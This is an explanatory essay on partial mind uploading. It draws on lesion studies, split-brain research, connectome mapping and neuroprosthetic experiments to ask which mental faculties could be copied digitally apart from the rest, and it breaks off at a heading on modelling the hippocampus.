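# Partial mind uploading: whether some of a person's faculties could continue digitally while others are lost

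## What it would mean to upload part of a mind

Mind uploading is the hypothetical process of moving or copying a person's mind from a brain to a computer. The resulting digital system, which is meant to carry on that person's mind, is also called an upload. Most discussions assume that the whole mind is uploaded. In a partial upload, a digital system carries only some of a person's mind or brain function, while the rest stays in living tissue or is lost. Nobody has uploaded a whole human mind. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the only complete maps of a nervous system's neurons and connections in 2025 came from small animals such as worms and fruit flies.

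Suppose engineers scan the brain of a retired teacher named Ruth and run a model of it on a computer. The model talks like Ruth, remembers her first classroom, holds her opinions about politics and can explain long division to a child. But the engineers recorded the strength of each connection between her neurons as a fixed number, and forming lasting memories depends on those connections changing. The copy can probably follow a conversation, because activity in the network may be enough for that, but an hour later it remembers none of it. Its latest lasting memories are still from before the scan.

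Zanichelli and colleagues grade models of brains on several scales, which is a useful way to think about such a copy. One scale measures plasticity, the change in connections between neurons on which learning depends, and runs from a completely static network to one whose connections grow and disappear. Another measures how long learning lasts, whether seconds, days or years. Ruth's copy would score well on the complexity of its behaviour but lowest on these two scales. It has kept most of her faculties (broad mental capacities such as language, vision, emotion, moral judgement or memory for events) but cannot add to one of them.

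### Simulation and emulation

A machine could sound like Ruth in two different ways. A simulation matches a system's outputs, whatever produces them inside. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the system's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, borrows the term "emulation" from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run another's software by reproducing the other's memory and processor, usually without modelling the underlying electronics.

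They also put the distinction in symbols. Let x be the state of a brain, I its input and O its output. Two rules then govern the brain:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

In a brain, the rule f takes the present state and the input to the next state, and g turns the state into behaviour. A model has its own state X and rules F and G. The model simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, given a one-to-one translation between the two sets of states. Taken strictly, these standards are too demanding, because tiny initial differences make chaotic systems drift apart, and even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's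 own noise, so that its behaviour is something the original might have done.

In this notation, Ruth's copy goes wrong because F does not change the strengths of her connections, which are part of the state x. In her living brain, f keeps changing them. The difference might not affect the outputs over ten minutes, but it would be obvious over a month. So whether the copy counts even as a simulation depends on how long one observes it.

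Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent an answer, because a diary contains far less information than the diarist's brain. An emulation of that brain would either have the memory or lack it for the same reasons as the diarist.

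Philosophers have a stricter notion than either of these, the functional isomorph. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), David Chalmers describes a system's functional organisation by listing its components, the states each component can take, and how each state depends on earlier states and on inputs. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share this organisation in enough detail to determine everything they are disposed to do, and if they are in corresponding states at the time. A sleeping twin of a waking person would fail the second condition. If each neuron in a brain were replaced by a silicon chip that responded exactly as the neuron would have, the result would be a functional isomorph of the original, but Ruth's copy is not one. Chalmers also grants that no program could be a functional isomorph of a brain if some of what neurons do cannot be computed.

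### The routes from brain to computer

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, sorts the possible methods by their speed and by what happens to the original brain. In destructive uploading, technicians might freeze a brain and work through it layer by layer, recording where the neurons are and how they connect. They would then load the record into a computer model that includes an account of how neurons behave. Nondestructive uploading would get the same information and leave the brain alive, so the person and the upload would exist side by side. The obstacle is imaging a living brain in enough detail. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that magnetic resonance imaging could never resolve details finer than about 7.7 micrometres in living tissue, because water molecules drift during the scan. Synapses are much smaller than that.

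Both of these methods are forms of scan-and-copy, in which the brain is scanned and then modeled. In gradual replacement, engineers exchange parts of the brain for artificial equivalents a few at a time while the brain keeps working. Chalmers's remaining route, reconstructive uploading, starts from records such as writings, video, genetic material and the testimony of friends. He also counts old brain scans as records, but uploading from a scan is scan-and-copy after a delay, so it is clearer to reserve "reconstruction from records" for cases where nobody scanned the brain.

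People often call this "transferring" a mind. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) sensibly objects that the word suggests something travelling through space. A scanner sends data, and whether the person goes with it is the point in dispute.

### Nanotransfer

The best-known version of gradual replacement is nanotransfer. In Chalmers's description, a tiny device enters the brain and attaches to a single neuron. It records how the neuron responds to its inputs and which other cells it connects to, and adjusts a model until the model behaves like the neuron. Then the device takes over the neuron's role. It may leave the cell's receptors and effectors (the parts that receive and send signals) in place and transfer the processing in between to an outside computer by radio. The device repeats this with other neurons until it has replaced them all.

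In his 1995 paper, Chalmers explains that a chip replacing a single neuron needs transducers, components that convert electrical signals and chemical ions to digital form and back, because all its neighbours are still biological. Once a second chip replaces the neuron next door, the two can exchange digital signals directly, without transducers between them. As the artificial region grows, biochemical interactions remain only at its edge.

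The roboticist Hans Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, imagined the same thing on a larger scale. A robot surgeon rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the exposed brain of an awake patient. It measures the top layer of tissue, writes a program that models that layer, and tunes the program until its signals almost match those of the cells. While the patient holds down a button, electrodes override the real tissue with the program's output, and the patient should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the redundant cells and goes a fraction of a millimetre deeper.

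The button is a clever test, but only of the program's present behavior. It would expose a program that sent the wrong signals, but not one that sent the right signals today and then failed to change with experience as the living cells would have over the following year. A patient could press and release the button all afternoon, approve each layer in good faith, and end up like Ruth's copy. The same problem applies to a nanotransfer device, which takes over once it imitates its neuron "well enough". Much depends on how long the device has observed the neuron and which aspects of the neuron's behavior it is designed to learn.

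Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that gradual replacement will come first. The equipment would have to scan a living, changing brain while connecting to it seamlessly at a scale below a thousandth of a millimetre. Anyone who could build that could more easily take a dead brain apart and scan the pieces.

### Three kinds of partial upload

Each route can stop short of a full upload, with a different result. If gradual replacement stops partway, or was only meant to cover one region, the result is a hybrid brain, a living brain in which artificial parts have replaced some of the natural ones. If a scan misses something, or the model leaves it out, the result is an incomplete emulation, a stand-alone digital copy that lacks some of the original's faculties, as Ruth's does. Reconstruction from records produces a digital imitation of a person without a brain scan, and the diary model is a modest example.

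| Kind | What it keeps | What it may lose | Does the original brain still exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid brain | The remaining living tissue, and whatever the device reproduces | Faculties that depended on the missing tissue, if the device is imperfect | Yes, in part |
| Incomplete emulation | The structure and activity that the scan and the model capture | Faculties that depend on what the scan or model leaves out, such as forming new memories | No after a destructive scan; yes after a nondestructive one |
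| Reconstruction from records | Style, opinions and facts that appear in the records | Memories that no record contains, and perhaps any likeness in inner workings | It makes no difference to the method; the person may be alive or long dead |

The terms used in the literature do not match this division. Chalmers uses "partial uploads" for people with hybrid brains, in which silicon circuits do exactly what the old tissue did, so no function is lost. His argument that these people would remain fully conscious depends on this exact match, so it does not automatically cover a hybrid brain with an imperfect device, still less a copy that has lost a faculty. Sandberg and Bostrom use "partial brain emulations" for models of a subsystem or a small volume of brain, which may not correspond to any person.

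Their scale of success also fits incomplete emulations poorly. It runs from a parts list of the brain, through an emulation with the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species, to an emulation of one individual that retains most of that individual's memories and skills. Ruth's copy has the memories and skills of the higher step but cannot learn, so it fails the lower one. Separate scales like those of Zanichelli and colleagues work better for a copy with some faculties but not others, while a single scale suits a project that is trying to get everything right.

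Reconstruction is the hardest of the three to classify. Chalmers thinks a superintelligent AI with detailed video and brain images could possibly produce something close to a functional isomorph of a dead person. The prospects look worse with only writings and recordings, for the reason the diary example illustrates, and the result may be only a simulation.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of replacing a mind piece by piece is older than the computer. Sandberg and Bostrom trace it to the scientist J. D. Bernal. In 1929 he predicted that artificial material would gradually take over what he considered the brain's inferior functions, including memory, and that swapping an organic brain cell for a synthetic one would not break the continuity of consciousness. His scheme therefore began with a partial upload. The philosophical side of the subject owes most to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and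 Persons* (1984), which does not discuss uploading. Parfit imagined a Teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body on Earth, records the state of every cell and builds an exact replica on Mars from new matter, and he asked whether the traveller had survived. Moravec's book *Mind Children*, from which *After Life* is adapted, brought the robot surgeon to a wide readership in 1988. Twenty years later, Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, turned the idea into a list of engineering requirements. The roadmap names consciousness and personal identity as its highest criteria of success but deliberately leaves them aside. Zanichelli and colleagues also leave them aside.

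### Four questions

Chalmers divides the question "will I survive?" into whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be me. A partial upload raises two more questions, one that comes before these and one that comes after.

The earlier question is whether faculties can be separated at all. The story of Ruth's copy assumes that a mind can lose the power to form memories and keep its reasoning, humour and affections unchanged. Amnesia gives this some support. As Parfit notes, most people with amnesia forget their past experiences but still know how to speak or swim. But this hardly shows that every faculty can be separated from the rest. For example, a designer who wanted to leave out fear might find that the copy lost judgement too.

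A creature is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. A complete physical description of a mouse, to use Chalmers's example, does not seem to tell us what being a mouse is like, or whether it is like anything. Functionalists hold that mental states depend on causal organisation and not on the material that realises it, so a computer with the right organisation could be conscious. Biological theorists deny that any nonbiological system could be. A partial upload complicates the dispute because it may have the right organisation in only some of its parts.

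Whether an upload would be the same person depends on what "same" means. Parfit gives the example of two white billiard balls, which may be qualitatively identical, or exactly alike, but are still two balls. If one is painted red, it no longer resembles its former self, but it is numerically identical with it, meaning that it is still the same ball. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit applies this distinction to the remark that since her accident a woman "is no longer the same person", which is about one woman whose character has changed. A perfect upload of Ruth would be like the second white ball, exactly similar to her but possibly someone else. A partial upload would differ from her in quality and might also be a different individual. Parfit thought that in some cases of partial replacement the question "would that be me?" has no answer.

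Suppose the copy is conscious and is Ruth. She would still have her past up to the day of the scan, her convictions, and the people she loves, but she could not form lasting new memories. If a friend died the following week, she could hear the news and grieve, then forget by evening that it had happened. She could make a promise, but someone else would have to remember it for her. How much of a life a partial copy would have depends on which faculty is lost and what the remaining ones needed it for.

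## Whether mental faculties can be separated from one another

Something close to what happened to Ruth's copy has happened to a living person. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville operated on Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy. Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, a structure deep inside each lobe. The seizures became less frequent, but Molaison, known in the research literature as H.M., could no longer form lasting memories of events. In 1957 Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported that he had an above-average IQ of 112, spoke normally and could still talk about his childhood.

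Milner also taught H.M. to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. Over three days he made fewer and fewer mistakes, as a healthy learner would, although he never remembered having tried before. So learning a skill did not depend on the tissue Scoville had removed, while remembering an event did.

### What a dissociation can prove

Neuropsychologists call H.M.'s pattern a single dissociation, meaning that brain damage impairs one ability and spares another. This pattern alone does not show that the two abilities rely on separate machinery. If remembering a conversation and tracing a star both draw on one general resource, and remembering the conversation takes more of it, a patient with half the normal amount might forget the conversation but still trace the star.

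A double dissociation addresses the possibility that a patient loses one function and keeps another only because the first is harder. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes it as a pattern in which one lesion impairs function 1 but not function 2, and a different lesion impairs function 2 but not function 1. The usual example is aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. Damage to Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, mainly impairs speaking, while damage to Wernicke's area, further back in the left temporal lobe, mainly impairs understanding. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but understand little, which should not happen if speaking were simply harder than understanding.

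*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof, due to Schmidt and Biafora, of why one shared resource cannot explain such a pair. Let p be the amount of the resource, and let the scores on two tests be

C = f(p) and D = g(p)

where neither score falls as p rises. Suppose that patient 1 does much worse than patient 2 on test C. Then patient 1 must have less of p. If patient 1 also does much better on test D, patient 1 must have more of p, which is a contradiction.

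The proof rules out a single process that drives both scores in the same direction, but it does not show that the brain contains two self-contained modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* points to a substantial literature in which connectionist networks, computer models made of many simple linked units, produce double dissociations without separable components in any strong sense. For example, *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* used a model of short-term memory with no dedicated verbal or spatial store. The model still reproduced a double dissociation between verbal and spatial tasks because the tasks' items differed in the features it encoded.

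Some mental faculties do seem to be separable. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory* describes a patient, JB, with a selective deficit in short-term memory for speech. It concludes that the phonological loop, the system that briefly holds speech sounds, is a distinct subsystem in the brain as well as in psychological theory, but allows that this may not apply to word meaning or to executive functions such as planning. *Recursive Subsystems in Aphasia and Alzheimer's Disease* reports that people with Broca's aphasia had trouble putting one sentence inside another ("she thinks that he left") but could still infer what other people were thinking and express it in simple clauses. People with moderate Alzheimer's disease could still form such sentences but had trouble with the inferences. Because Alzheimer's disease damages the brain widely, these results are better evidence that the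 two abilities are distinct than that each has its own location in the brain.

### Working without a part, and working without the rest

All of these studies test which abilities remain after brain damage, so they do not show whether a faculty could work by itself. H.M. could talk, reason and learn skills without most of his hippocampus, but his case does not show that a hippocampus could remember anything without the rest of the brain. A double dissociation has the same limit, because it compares two damaged brains, each missing a different piece, and neither piece ever runs by itself.

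Evidence from brain lesions supports the possibility of an incomplete emulation like Ruth's, but it offers very little support for copying one faculty without the others.

A faculty copied alone would need inputs in their usual form and something to use its outputs. Vision, for example, relies on signals from the eyes and from other parts of the brain that direct attention and carry expectations. Its outputs are useful because other systems use them to name an object, reach for it or remember it. When a device replaces a region of a living brain, the surrounding tissue supplies the inputs and uses the outputs. For a stand-alone faculty, engineers would have to write a substitute for the rest of the brain. A stream of images might be enough for the early stages of vision. For moral judgement, the substitute would have to supply an understanding of the situation, some concern for the people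 in it and a memory of what they had done, so it would already include most of a mind.

Surgery for severe epilepsy can leave a large part of the brain alive but disconnected from the rest. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons cut the connections of the diseased half of the brain, or of a large portion of it, and leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply intact. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of ten awake children before surgery and between 7 and 35 months afterwards. The connected half showed the normal pattern of wakefulness. The isolated cortex produced large, slow waves, and the balance between its slow and fast activity matched that of healthy children in deep sleep.

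Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, studied similar patients with functional MRI, which measures brain activity indirectly through blood oxygen. They examined the default-mode network, a set of regions that becomes more active when people remember, anticipate or daydream. In the eight isolated hemispheres with enough undamaged tissue to analyse, activity in these regions still rose and fell together much as it does in healthy people. Bauer and colleagues regard this as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Colombo and colleagues note that such networks also persist in coma, under general anaesthesia and in deep sleep.

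Together, the two results suggest that the isolated cortex keeps much of its organisation but loses the activity typical of a waking brain, probably because it no longer receives signals from the brainstem and thalamus. This evidence is limited because the tissue was already diseased, and even before surgery its activity looked more like drowsiness than full wakefulness. Still, it suggests that a perfect copy of the connections within a region would not behave like that region in a waking person unless something also supplied the missing signals.

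### What half a brain can do

After a hemispherectomy, in which surgeons remove or disconnect one hemisphere of the brain, the other hemisphere often functions well. *Hemihydranencephaly* cites a series of 71 children, on average seven years old, whose cognitive performance changed little after the surgery. In *Reorganization of the Social Brain*, three adults who had lost the right hemisphere had a mean IQ of about 94, compared with 99 for four healthy adults.

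These figures can make outcomes look better than they are. The three adults had all finished high school and may not be typical. Of the 26 patients whom Bauer and colleagues scanned, 22 had IQ scores, which ranged from 47 to 102 with a median of 77. "Little change" also means little change from before surgery, when the child had a whole brain but was having constant seizures.

The remaining brain tissue can take over much of language. *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) summarises a French study of six children who had surgery on the left hemisphere, the dominant one for language, between the ages of four and eight. Four of them had aphasia before the operation. Their verbal comprehension returned to normal over the following three to eight years, but they remained weak at judging grammar, repeating words and producing statements.

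So a faculty can survive the loss of the tissue that usually supports it, at least in a child. This makes it harder to copy a faculty by copying a particular brain region, because the right region may differ from one person to the next. Such recovery also depends on plasticity. A static copy such as Ruth's could not relearn language with its right hemisphere, so any gap the scan left in its language areas would be permanent.

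### How divided is a split brain?

In a callosotomy, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two hemispheres, to stop seizures from spreading. Both hemispheres keep their connections to the body. Each receives visual information from the opposite side of space and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech.

Classic experiments by Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others in the 1960s suggested that split-brain surgery left two separate minds. A patient shown an object on the left would say they had seen nothing, then pick out the same object with the left hand. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers on both sides of the later dispute, describes a patient called Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, but had no idea why.

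The separation between the hemispheres of split-brain patients was never complete. Most of these patients cannot judge whether two shapes on opposite sides of the visual field match, but they can usually tell whether two line segments on opposite sides would meet if extended. They also see motion when a dot vanishes on one side and another appears on the other. In daily life they behave normally and report feeling unchanged.

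The dispute sharpened with *Split brain* (2017), in which Yair Pinto and colleagues studied two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely severed. The patients could not compare stimuli across the midline of the visual field, but they could report a stimulus anywhere in it and recognise its location, orientation and identity well above chance, whether they answered in speech or with either hand. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation had divided perception but not consciousness.

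Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, replied that the hemispheres might be cooperating without being united. They might do this by cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere makes a tiny movement of the eyes or face that gives information to the other. In a 1971 experiment, a patient known as LB correctly named digits that appeared on his left, but took longer for larger numbers. He explained that he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out". In another test, researchers showed the word "hot" to one hemisphere of a patient known as JW and "dog" to the other. His left hand drew a fire and then a dog, but never a hot dog. Either hemisphere can apparently guide the hand, so a single drawing can depict both words even if no part of the brain has combined them.

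De Haan and colleagues add a third explanation, that information crosses through the deeper connections which surgeons leave intact. They agreed in 2020 that the evidence could not settle whether these patients had one conscious mind or two. The question was still open at the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's 2026 symposium *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*. Michael Miller reported no sign of unified control in a new group of German patients, some of whom had repeated Pinto's task while a camera tracked their eyes. De Haan argued again that splitting perception need not create two agents. The eye tracking makes Miller's result more persuasive about control, since it guards against one obvious way of cheating, but it does not show whether divided control means divided consciousness.

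The most useful finding for partial uploading comes from a patient in the same German group. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compares three people whose corpus callosum surgeons had cut completely with a man called BT, who had kept about one centimetre at the back. In some trials the same hemisphere received the stimulus and controlled the response, while others required the two hemispheres to communicate, such as when a blindfolded patient had to name an object held in the left hand. Standard anatomy predicted that BT would pass only the visual tests, because the part he had kept mainly links the visual areas. He passed every test, including those of touch and language, while the other three showed clear signs of disconnection.

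BT's result suggests that a faculty may need a much narrower link to the rest of the brain than its normal wiring provides, although the evidence comes from one man and bedside tests with few trials. If so, an artificial region might not have to reproduce every connection across its border. However, BT's tests took place almost six years after his operation, so his brain had had a long time to learn to use what was left.

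### Functions spread across the brain

Recordings from healthy animals suggest that the brain is less neatly divided by function than lesion studies imply. In the largest such study, the International Brain Laboratory, a research collaboration, trained 139 mice on the same task in twelve laboratories. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. It received water for a correct answer and a burst of noise for a wrong one. On some trials there was no patch, so the mouse could only guess based on which side had been more common recently. The mice guessed correctly on 58.7% of these trials.

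For *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025), Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues inserted fine probes 699 times across 279 brain areas and recorded 621,733 units, some of them clusters of several neurons. The main analysis used 62,857 clearly isolated neurons in 201 regions. The researchers tested how well each region's activity reflected the side on which the patch appeared, the mouse's choice, the movement of the wheel and the outcome.

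Signals about the patch were the least widespread. They appeared first in the visual thalamus, after about 34 milliseconds, then in the visual cortex, and reached parts of the midbrain and hindbrain after 100 milliseconds or more. After the researchers controlled for the mouse's choice and other variables, only 0.5% of neurons responded to the side of the patch. About 4% reflected the choice in the tenth of a second before the wheel moved. Many of the strongest choice signals were in the hindbrain, midbrain and cerebellum, while those in the cortex were relatively weak. The researchers could read the speed of the wheel from 163 of the 201 regions, and the outcome from nearly all of them.

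A region can carry information about a decision without being necessary for it. Meshulam and colleagues note that other researchers have silenced regions apparently involved in decisions without much effect on behaviour. The widespread reward signals may come partly from licking up the water. Even so, these results count against any plan to upload a person's decision-making by copying one part of the brain. A copy of the cortex alone would leave out many of the strongest choice signals.

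Control is spread out differently in the fruit fly. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, mapped the roughly 160,000 neurons, and the connections between them, in an adult fly's brain and ventral nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord. They then estimated how strongly a signal starting in one neuron would affect any other. By this measure, sensory neurons have the strongest influence on the neurons that drive muscles and organs in the same part of the body. For example, sensory cells in the throat have the greatest influence on the neurons that move the throat. Longer connections link these local loops into groups for behaviours such as walking, feeding and escape, while the regions for learning and navigation have a weaker, supervisory influence.

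These estimates come from anatomy and still need experimental tests. Rachel Wilson, one of the researchers, said in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* that nobody knows whether human brains work similarly. The fly does seem to have modules, but they correspond to body parts and behaviours rather than to mental categories such as memory or judgement. Many of the loops also pass through the body, so a copy of the nervous system alone would break them.

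### Uploading only a person's memory

Suppose Ruth uploads only her memory. A former pupil asks the copy, "Who was the boy who cried on your first day?" To answer, the copy must understand the question. That takes knowledge of words and grammar, and a short-term store, like the one damaged in JB, to hold the start of the sentence until the end arrives.

The question then has to work as a cue. According to a theory that Timothy Teyler and Pascal DiScenna proposed in 1986, the hippocampus stores something like an index, which records the areas of the cortex that were active together during an event. Later, a fragment of the original pattern, such as the words "first day", reactivates the index entry, which reactivates the rest of the pattern. On this theory, a copy of Ruth's hippocampus alone would contain the index but not the cortical patterns it refers to. H.M.'s case also suggests that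 memories are not stored in the hippocampus alone, since he could talk about his childhood after losing most of his. However, later interviews suggested that he had kept general knowledge of his early life better than particular episodes.

Much of the content of a memory seems to be stored in the brain's sensory areas. In 1998 the psychologists David Rubin and Daniel Greenberg reviewed eleven patients who had lost their long-term visual memory. All of them had also lost memories that were not purely visual, and many could recall almost nothing of their lives before the injury. If a woman's memory of a classroom consists partly of seeing a boy's red face again, a digital copy of her needs a good part of her visual system to keep that memory.

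Ruth's memory also depends on some of her emotions. In 1995 Larry Cahill and colleagues studied a patient with damage on both sides of the brain to the amygdala, a structure that is important for fear and other emotions. The patient remembered the ordinary parts of a story as well as healthy people did, but did not remember the upsetting part better, as healthy people usually do. Ruth probably remembers the crying boy, and has forgotten the children who sat quietly, because she felt sorry for him or was afraid that she had done something wrong. The amygdala had already done much to strengthen that memory by the time of the scan, so the copy might keep the memory without an amygdala. But it would recall the memory without the feeling. Feelings also act as cues, so someone who is frightened in a new job may remember other first days.

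Finally, the copy has to judge whether the face it recalls belongs to that day or another, and then say the name. People with damage to the frontal lobes sometimes fail at this checking step and sincerely report events that never happened. By now the project has copied Ruth's hippocampus, her language areas, much of her sensory cortex, her amygdala and part of her frontal lobes. Engineers could leave out the control of movement, balance and breathing, but hardly anything that most people would call her mind. A simpler version could store a list of facts about her life for another system to search, but that would be more like her diary than her memory.

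### Which faculties look more separable

The early stages of perception are the best candidates for copying alone. They occupy a limited set of areas, information passes through them in a fairly fixed order, and engineers can specify the input. People who lose their sight also keep the rest of their minds. Short-term memory for speech is the next best candidate, because JB's deficit was selective and the system has a narrow function, although it would be of little use without language.

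The ability to form new memories of events is easy to remove, as H.M. shows, but it ranks third because its purpose is to link what other systems are doing, which makes it a poor candidate for copying alone. Language is harder to place. It separates from reasoning about other minds, and its own parts separate from one another, but knowing what words mean draws on knowledge of nearly everything else. Reading single words may be more separable than recognising faces. *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection* reports that people who had lost visual areas on one side of the brain in childhood were worse at recognising faces and objects but not words. Its proposed explanation is that word recognition depends mainly on one hemisphere, while both share face recognition.

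Remembering one's own past is even less separable, since it reuses vision, language and emotion. Emotion, decision-making and moral judgement are probably the least separable. The evidence for this is less direct, because a mouse turning a wheel for water is very different from a person deciding whether to forgive a friend. But since signals about choice and reward are so widespread in the mouse brain, the human faculties, which also draw on memory and language, are unlikely to be easier to isolate.

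## Replacing part of a living brain with a device

A device inside a living brain can rely on the surrounding tissue to supply its inputs and use its outputs. So far engineers have taken this approach with single neurons, one reflex in anaesthetised rats and, in a much weaker sense, part of the human hippocampus.

### The general procedure

Suppose a team wants to replace region B, which receives signals from region A and sends signals to region C. The team first records A and B together while an animal does a task that depends on B. It then builds a model that turns A's signals into the signals B would have sent. Next it connects the model to the brain, using some electrodes to record from A and others to stimulate C. Finally it silences B, for example with a drug, and checks whether the animal can still do the task. Without silencing B, nobody could tell whether the device or B was responsible.

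A team can build the model as a black box, fitting a general-purpose equation to the recordings without considering how B works. Or it can build a simplified version of the mechanism from the circuit's known anatomy and physiology, as *A cerebellar neuroprosthetic system* recommends.

### Electronic neurons in living circuits

Replacing a single neuron is the smallest version of the procedure. In *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*, Renaud-Le Masson, Le Masson and colleagues (1992) connected simulated neurons to living ones in real time. The method is now called dynamic clamp. An electrode measures a living cell's voltage, a computer calculates the current a real synapse would pass at that voltage, and the electrode injects it. The loop repeats so quickly that the cell responds much as it would to a natural synapse.

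Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tried this on a circuit of 14 neurons that pumps food from a lobster's stomach into its digestive system. Each neuron fires chaotically by itself, but together they produce a steady rhythm (Abarbanel, 2000, *Small Networks of Biological and Electronic Neurons*). A single cell's behaviour has only three to five active degrees of freedom, so a simple circuit can imitate it. In October 1999, the university announced that the team had integrated an electronic neuron into the lobster circuit (UCSD, 1999).

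Szucs, Varona and colleagues (2000), in *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms*, also isolated some of the living neurons, which disrupted their rhythm. They found that coupling these neurons to the electronic neuron restored the rhythm, even when the electronic neuron was itself firing irregularly. That is encouraging for repairing circuits, but it means a restored rhythm is only weak evidence that the replacement matched the original cell.

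Hybrid circuits also help researchers study the brain. In *Feedback inhibition controls spike transfer in hybrid thalamic circuits*, from 2002, Le Masson and colleagues rebuilt part of the thalamus, which relays most sensory signals to the cortex. They connected living relay cells to artificial inhibitory cells and supplied simulated signals from the eye. Because they had built the synapses, they could adjust the strength of the inhibitory feedback. Above a critical strength, the circuit began to oscillate, and its output no longer followed the timing of the incoming signals.

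Later artificial neurons copied living ones more closely. Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal solid state neurons*, estimated the properties of individual ion channels from recordings of hippocampal and respiratory neurons, then set analogue circuits to the same values. When they injected the same currents into chip and cell, the two responded almost identically. However, this tested only a single cell's electrical response. The chip did not replace a neuron in a living network, and its settings did not change with experience.

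### A chip that learned when to blink

Hogri, Bamford and colleagues (2015) built a device that did learn, described in *A neuro-inspired model-based closed-loop neuroprosthesis*. They chose a task that depends on a small, well-mapped part of the cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain that helps time and coordinate movement. In this task, an animal hears a sound and then feels a puff of air near its eye. After enough repetitions, it blinks before the puff arrives. If the sound keeps coming without the puff, the blink gradually disappears.

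The researchers played a 400-millisecond burst of noise into one of each rat's ears, and the puff began 300 milliseconds after the noise did. Signals about the noise reach the cerebellum through the pontine nucleus, and signals about the puff through the inferior olive. Electrodes recorded groups of neurons in both places, and the chip filtered the recordings to detect the noise and the puff. To make the rat blink, the chip sent a train of pulses to the facial nucleus, which controls the eyelid muscles. In one of the three rats, the researchers recorded the puff signal at an earlier point on its route, where it was easier to detect.

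The chip's entire memory was the strength, w, of one artificial synapse. Each time the chip detected the noise, it started an internal signal at a height set by w and let it decay. If the signal fell below a fixed threshold, the chip triggered a blink. After each trial, w changed by a small step:

w → w − d, if the chip detected the noise and the puff together

w → w + p, if it detected the noise alone

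At first w was too high for the signal to reach the threshold. Each pairing lowered w, so the chip eventually began to trigger blinks, late to begin with and then earlier. Once a blink began before the puff, electrical interference from the stimulation hid the puff signal for 150 milliseconds. The chip then registered the noise without the puff and raised w again, which delayed the next blink. The blinks therefore settled around the time of the puff. In a healthy cerebellum, an inhibitory connection to the inferior olive stabilizes the timing of the blinks.

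In the rat that learned best, the first blink came on the 53rd trial. By the last third of training, the chip triggered a blink on 45% of trials, on average 313 milliseconds after the noise began. The blinks stopped within five trials after the puffs ended. Detection errors hurt performance in the other two rats. In one, the chip detected only 40% of the noises and 29% of the puffs, and it triggered blinks on 22.5% of trials. In the other, false detections of the puff drove w too low, so the blinks came far too early, at 169 milliseconds, and returned near the end of the session without any puffs. The team set the chip to learn within 60 trials, while a rat normally needs 300 to 500.

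The rats were under deep anaesthesia throughout, which silenced the original learning circuit. An anaesthetised rat does not learn to blink at a sound, and these rats never blinked unless the chip made them. The anaesthesia therefore made it clear that the device produced the learned blink, but it also made the device's task easier. In an awake rat, background activity is higher, and the animal's own movements would produce signals that the chip could register as a puff. Even under anaesthesia the recordings drifted. *A cerebellar neuroprosthetic system*, which reports a closely related experiment, found that slow changes in the activity of the inferior olive made learning unstable. Its revised model handled these changes in tests on recorded data.

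The chip also did very little of what a cerebellum does. It controlled only whether and when a blink of fixed strength and length began, whereas the living circuit also controls how the eyelid moves. To learn the same blink, the living circuit may rely on changes in hundreds of thousands or even millions of synapses.

Hogri and colleagues compare the two ways of building a model to two kinds of amnesia. A black-box model can reproduce what a particular brain had already learned but can't learn anything new, like a patient with anterograde amnesia. Ruth's static copy has this problem. A chip like theirs can learn, but it starts without any of the habits the lost tissue had acquired, like a patient with retrograde amnesia. The ideal replacement would keep what the tissue had learned and continue to learn, but nobody has built one.

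### Modelling the hippocampus

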